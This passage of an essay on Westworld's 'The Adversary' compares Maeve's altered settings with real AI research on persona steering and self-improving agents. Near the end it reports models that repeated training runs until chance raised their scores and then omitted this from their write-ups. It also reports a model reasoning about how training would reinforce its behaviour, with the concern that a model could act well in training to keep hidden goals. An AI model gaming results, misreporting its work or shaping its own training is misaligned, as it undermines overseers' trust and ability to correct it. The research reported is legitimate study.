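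The company that put Maeve in the brothel also wrote her love for her daughter, which is as programmed as her wish to escape. *Westworld*'s second season emphasizes this, and *Get to the Next Screen* (2018) notes that almost everyone Maeve meets tells her the girl isn't her child. IAI argues that her decision to leave the train can't have come from her current programming because that held no information about the daughter. But the motive was still in her from an older build. In the same episode, Bernard refuses to remove the memories because too much of her depends on them, which is hard to reconcile with IAI's argument.

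The motives differ in two ways, however. Ford didn't intend Maeve's attachment to her child to take her off the train. According to Criminal Element's *Westworld 2.09*, he says in the second season that he never suspected the urge to save her child would override her instructions. Maeve also knows where the attachment came from when she acts on it, whereas she could continue the escape only by refusing to believe where her wish to escape came from. She therefore acts knowingly and gains independence from Ford without having to invent a motive from nothing.

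*Get to the Next Screen* gives little weight to the fact that Maeve, Dolores (the park's oldest host) and her admirer Teddy all question their installed attachments and all end up following them. A host who examined such an attachment and dropped it would certainly be more striking. But most parents who reflect on their love for their children also keep it, and nobody concludes from this that they couldn't reflect.

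### The showrunners' answer

Jonathan Nolan, who ran the series with Lisa Joy and directed the finale, has said that leaving the train wasn't in the script Maeve had been given. Entertainment Tonight reports that he called it "really the first decision she's ever made" at the PaleyFest television festival in March 2017. Gulf News' *‘Westworld’ secrets revealed at PaleyFest* quotes him as adding that viewers were witnessing "the birth of free will", while Stolworthy (2017), in *Westworld showrunners confirm little-known fact about season 1 finale*, gives the phrase as "the first free will".

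The direction supports him. Nolan explained on a podcast soon after the finale, quoted by Uproxx, that a Steadicam, a stabilised camera, leads Maeve onto the train and that the scene switches to a handheld camera as she decides. The crew used a handheld camera only one other time that season, in a moment with Dolores.

Nolan's word is good evidence that Ford's storyline ended with Maeve staying on the train, and the second season supports it. It is much weaker evidence on whether departing from the storyline amounts to free will. Beckner could accept everything Nolan says about the plot and still maintain that Maeve followed the stronger of two coded motives.

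"Ever" also seems too strong. According to Uproxx, Nolan said on the podcast that it was the first real decision Maeve had made "all season", which allows for an earlier one. "Trace Decay" may show one. After a guest, the Man in Black, murders her daughter, Maeve stops responding to voice commands and stabs herself in the throat so that nobody can erase her memory of the girl. Crabill calls this her first flash of independence, and it happens before she meets Felix or has any of her settings raised.

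## How far the episode describes real AI

The game writer Emily Short thinks stories about conscious machines are usually about people. A journalist asked her about *Westworld* before she had seen it, and she replied that such art is often about "groups of people who feel entitled to the labor and service of others", or about governments and corporations, which she regards as half-programmed already. She still thought so after watching the first season, as she explains in her essay *These Violent Delights*.

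"The Adversary" gives her plenty of support. The company uses Maeve as a prostitute, and the advice that wins Sylvester over comes from her work at the brothel. Short also thinks that people who leave a controlling relationship or a damaging ideology face the hosts' main problem, which is working out who you are when others have shaped your mind for their own ends. She complains that the series gives much less attention to inequality among humans, although the park costs $40,000 a day and its workers could never afford a visit. Her complaint is a little unfair to this episode, which gives Felix a good deal of screen time.

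Short's argument also helps explain why the hosts are built to mind how they are treated, which makes little commercial sense. A company that wanted obedient workers would do better to build contented ones. If Maeve had been content, she might have learned the truth from Felix and gone back to work at the saloon. But the story needs the guests to exploit the hosts and the hosts to mind it. In the finale, Ford gives a reason within the plot when he says that suffering is essential to consciousness.

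Short doubts that *Westworld* describes real AI accurately. From what the series reveals, the hosts' personalities seem to be largely hard-coded, with structured scripts and layers of memory. The AI that impressed her in 2016 instead learned from huge amounts of data and absorbed beliefs nobody had deliberately put there. Her example is word2vec, a program that learned how words relate to each other from text containing millions of words and picked up sexist assumptions about doctors and nurses.

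Bugaj, who oversaw android personality design at Hanson Robotics, still saw a lesson about learning in the series, telling Inverse that the ethics and morals "you teach an entity are what it learns". This fairly describes systems trained on data, but it doesn't fit the settings scene, where Maeve's loyalty is a number that someone can change without teaching her anything.

### Predictions made during the first two seasons

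Nautilus interviewed Simon Stringer, who directed an Oxford centre for theoretical neuroscience and AI, for *Westworld Is Strikingly Real* (2016), published six days after the first-season finale. Asked whether people could strictly limit an AI that had access to its memories and could modify its own program, he said it was hard to know what control they might have. He added that researchers wanted machine consciousness to provide autonomy, and that conscious machines would be unpredictable. He saw no threat to humanity in the AI of the time, because it didn't begin to understand the world.

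Stringer expected nothing like the hosts within a century. He thought that with enough funding, researchers might build basic conscious systems, somewhere between a mouse and a rat, within 20 years. He wanted them to start with simple artificial animals and work up to more complex ones. He called it "a dead end" to build a chatbot to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

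That last prediction now looks wrong. Language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, do much more than imitate conversation. According to the *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026, AI agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. Stringer could still argue that these agents don't understand the world as a rat does, but developers built them without first building a machine that does. His other two forecasts are for dates still years away.

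The roboticist Robin Murphy was more sceptical about machines like Maeve. In Science Friday's *Consciousness At The Center Of ‘Westworld’s’ Maze* (2018), broadcast during the second season, she said that researchers didn't yet know how to get from a narrow exchange, such as booking an appointment, to a broad conversation. Chatbots can now hold broad conversations, so this claim is also out of date. She also rejected the idea that self-awareness might simply emerge, because "we don't know how to write that code" and programmers build explicit limits on initiative into their systems.

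Nobody has shown that a machine has become self-aware, so Murphy may still be right. But her reason is weaker now, because developers train a language model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and some of what it does surprises them.

### Turning a trait up or down

The research compared with the settings scene below wasn't about *Westworld*, and the researchers didn't make the comparisons themselves. The change to Maeve's loyalty comes closest to something they can do now. Personalities learned from data can also have adjustable settings like those in the attribute matrix, although Short's contrast between coded and learned personalities seemed to rule this out.

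In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced "persona vectors", a way of finding a personality trait inside a language model and adjusting it. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers have the model answer questions once with an instruction to show a trait, such as flattery, and once with an instruction not to. They average the activations for each set of answers, and the difference between the averages is the persona vector:

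$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

To turn the trait up, they add a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here α is the position of the slider. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, the vector is (2, −1). Setting α to 0.5 then changes an activation of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). The method doesn't require retraining the model. A negative α turns the trait down, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests as a way to correct unwanted traits picked up in training.

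In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) built sliders for a language model's "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When they tested three of the sliders separately, moving one up or down within a safe range steadily raised or lowered that trait in the model's answers, as scored by another language model.

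Delos designed its hosts to have adjustable traits, but researchers have to find out which traits they can adjust in a real model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried 53 traits in two models. Of 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, they could increase 16 in one model but only seven in the other. They also tried nine traits that matter for carrying out tasks, including autonomy, curiosity and resourcefulness. Both models already showed these strongly, and steering at full strength raised them by an average of only four points out of 100 in one model and two in the other. A real Felix would therefore have little room to make either model more autonomous.

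### Side effects

Maeve is as articulate as ever after her adjustments, but language models often become less articulate after theirs. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards 50 kinds of behaviour and compared the results with those from telling it how to behave. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Score when steered | Score when told |
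|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misbehaviour, such as deception and manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

For dispositions, steering worked about as well as instructions, but it worked much worse for roles that call for particular knowledge. It also made the answers less coherent. They scored 49.3 for coherence on average, compared with about 88 with instructions, and the steered model often lost track of the question. Stronger steering didn't always strengthen the trait, which typically peaked at a low or moderate setting and then faded as the text became incoherent. The averages cover all the trials, so a carefully chosen setting may do less harm.

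Changing several traits at once is harder still. Felix adjusts three of Maeve's settings in one sitting, and none seems to disturb the others. When Hoppe and colleagues combined vectors they had prepared separately, the model became incoherent before its personality had changed much. The first vector altered the activations, so the second no longer matched them. They avoided this by preparing each new vector on activations that the earlier ones had already shifted.

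Even so, they had to limit each slider, stopping before the model's text became 50 per cent less predictable by a standard measure or its score on ordinary tests fell by 25 per cent. These limits were needed because the model breaks down beyond them, whereas Delos chose to cap Maeve's intelligence.

Some traits are also entangled. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that agreeableness and openness were partly linked, and that forcing their vectors apart made the steering much less effective. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their general traits in one model and found that two adjustable traits could severely weaken each other. This never happened when the model already showed one of the two traits strongly. A chart with twenty independent numbers therefore oversimplifies the language models that researchers have tested.

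A simpler way to change a model's personality is to tell it what to be like. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality descriptions in the instructions consistently overrode steering vectors. If Maeve worked like that and Felix lowered her loyalty slider, Sylvester could cancel the change by instructing her to be loyal.

### A program that edits its own code

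Maeve needs Felix to move the sliders, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits its own code. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues think such proofs are impossible in practice, so their program tries each change and measures the result.

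The program starts with a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score before later changes raised it.

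The table gives the percentage of programming tasks that the first agent and the best later agent each solved. In the last four rows, the researchers gave the best agent from one run a different language model or a different test, without letting it adapt.

| Test | First agent | Best later agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, which involves fixing existing software | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, which uses several programming languages | 14.2 | 30.7 |
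| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, after developing on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, after developing on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The improvements to the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents were mostly practical. Agents could now view selected lines instead of a whole file, replace a short piece of text, and attempt a problem several times and have a language model choose the best answer. The underlying language model and the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed the same. Maeve's upgrade is nearly the reverse, since it improves her mind but not her tools.

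Still, there was some feedback of the kind an intelligence explosion would need. In a comparison where the original agent made every modification, progress soon slowed, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents. But the process was expensive and slow, with one run on SWE-bench taking about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues also accept that the fixed language model limits how much their program can improve.

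Later programs have loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. That is closer to Maeve's situation, since she has herself altered while carrying out a blackmail. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to make modifications.

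### Inventing a better way to train

To become more intelligent as Maeve does, a system would have to improve the language model itself, for example by finding a better training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, with no internet access. Each model had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

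On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after allowing for the much slower training it caused. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, although they acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

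Two newer models couldn't fully match the human method either, although they had probably learned about it in training. This suggests carrying out an idea is difficult even for a model that already knows it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, but they think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

This was only one test with one target, and AI can speed up research without completing a project alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. According to AISI, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas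 and results to pursue.

AI systems now help make AI more capable, and METR estimates that they help a lot. But the process is much harder than in the episode. Felix makes Maeve more intelligent by moving a slider, whereas Sol and Fable 5 used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and mostly failed to find out what to change.

### Knowing that training changes you

Maeve starts asking for alterations once she understands that other people can alter her. GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has shown slightly similar behaviour. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in routine tests reviewed for the safety organisation Apollo Research, the model occasionally reasoned about how training would change it. It considered, for example, that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions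 more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tests didn't mention training.

Felix moves the sliders for Maeve, but GLM-5.3 could influence its future only by behaving in a way that it thought training would reinforce. Maeve lowers her loyalty, while GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, in the examples that Højmark and Newman found. Højmark and Newman are still worried, because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals for later.

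The case also bears on Murphy's remark about code that nobody knows how to write. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from training by trial and error, as the model reasoned more and more about how it was being tested and what would earn a reward. If so, nobody wrote it. But Murphy was asked about consciousness, and reasoning about its own training doesn't prove that a model is conscious.

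### No slider for intelligence

Bulk apperception is the least realistic thing on Maeve's tablet. When a Science Friday listener asked whether AI could become more intelligent than humans, Murphy asked what "more intelligent" meant, since machines already outperformed people at some tasks. The neuroscientist Steve Ramirez agreed and said his phone finds a better route to a restaurant than he can.

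Researchers do summarise a model's abilities in one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Such a score measures how well a model has done, but researchers can't change the model's abilities by adjusting it. Persona vectors don't offer a way to do this either, because they work best on dispositions, can't supply knowledge that a role requires, and make a model less coherent at high settings.

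The nearest thing to Maeve's slider is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, has low, medium and high settings. A higher setting can produce better answers to hard questions by giving the model longer to use the abilities it already has, but it doesn't change the model itself.
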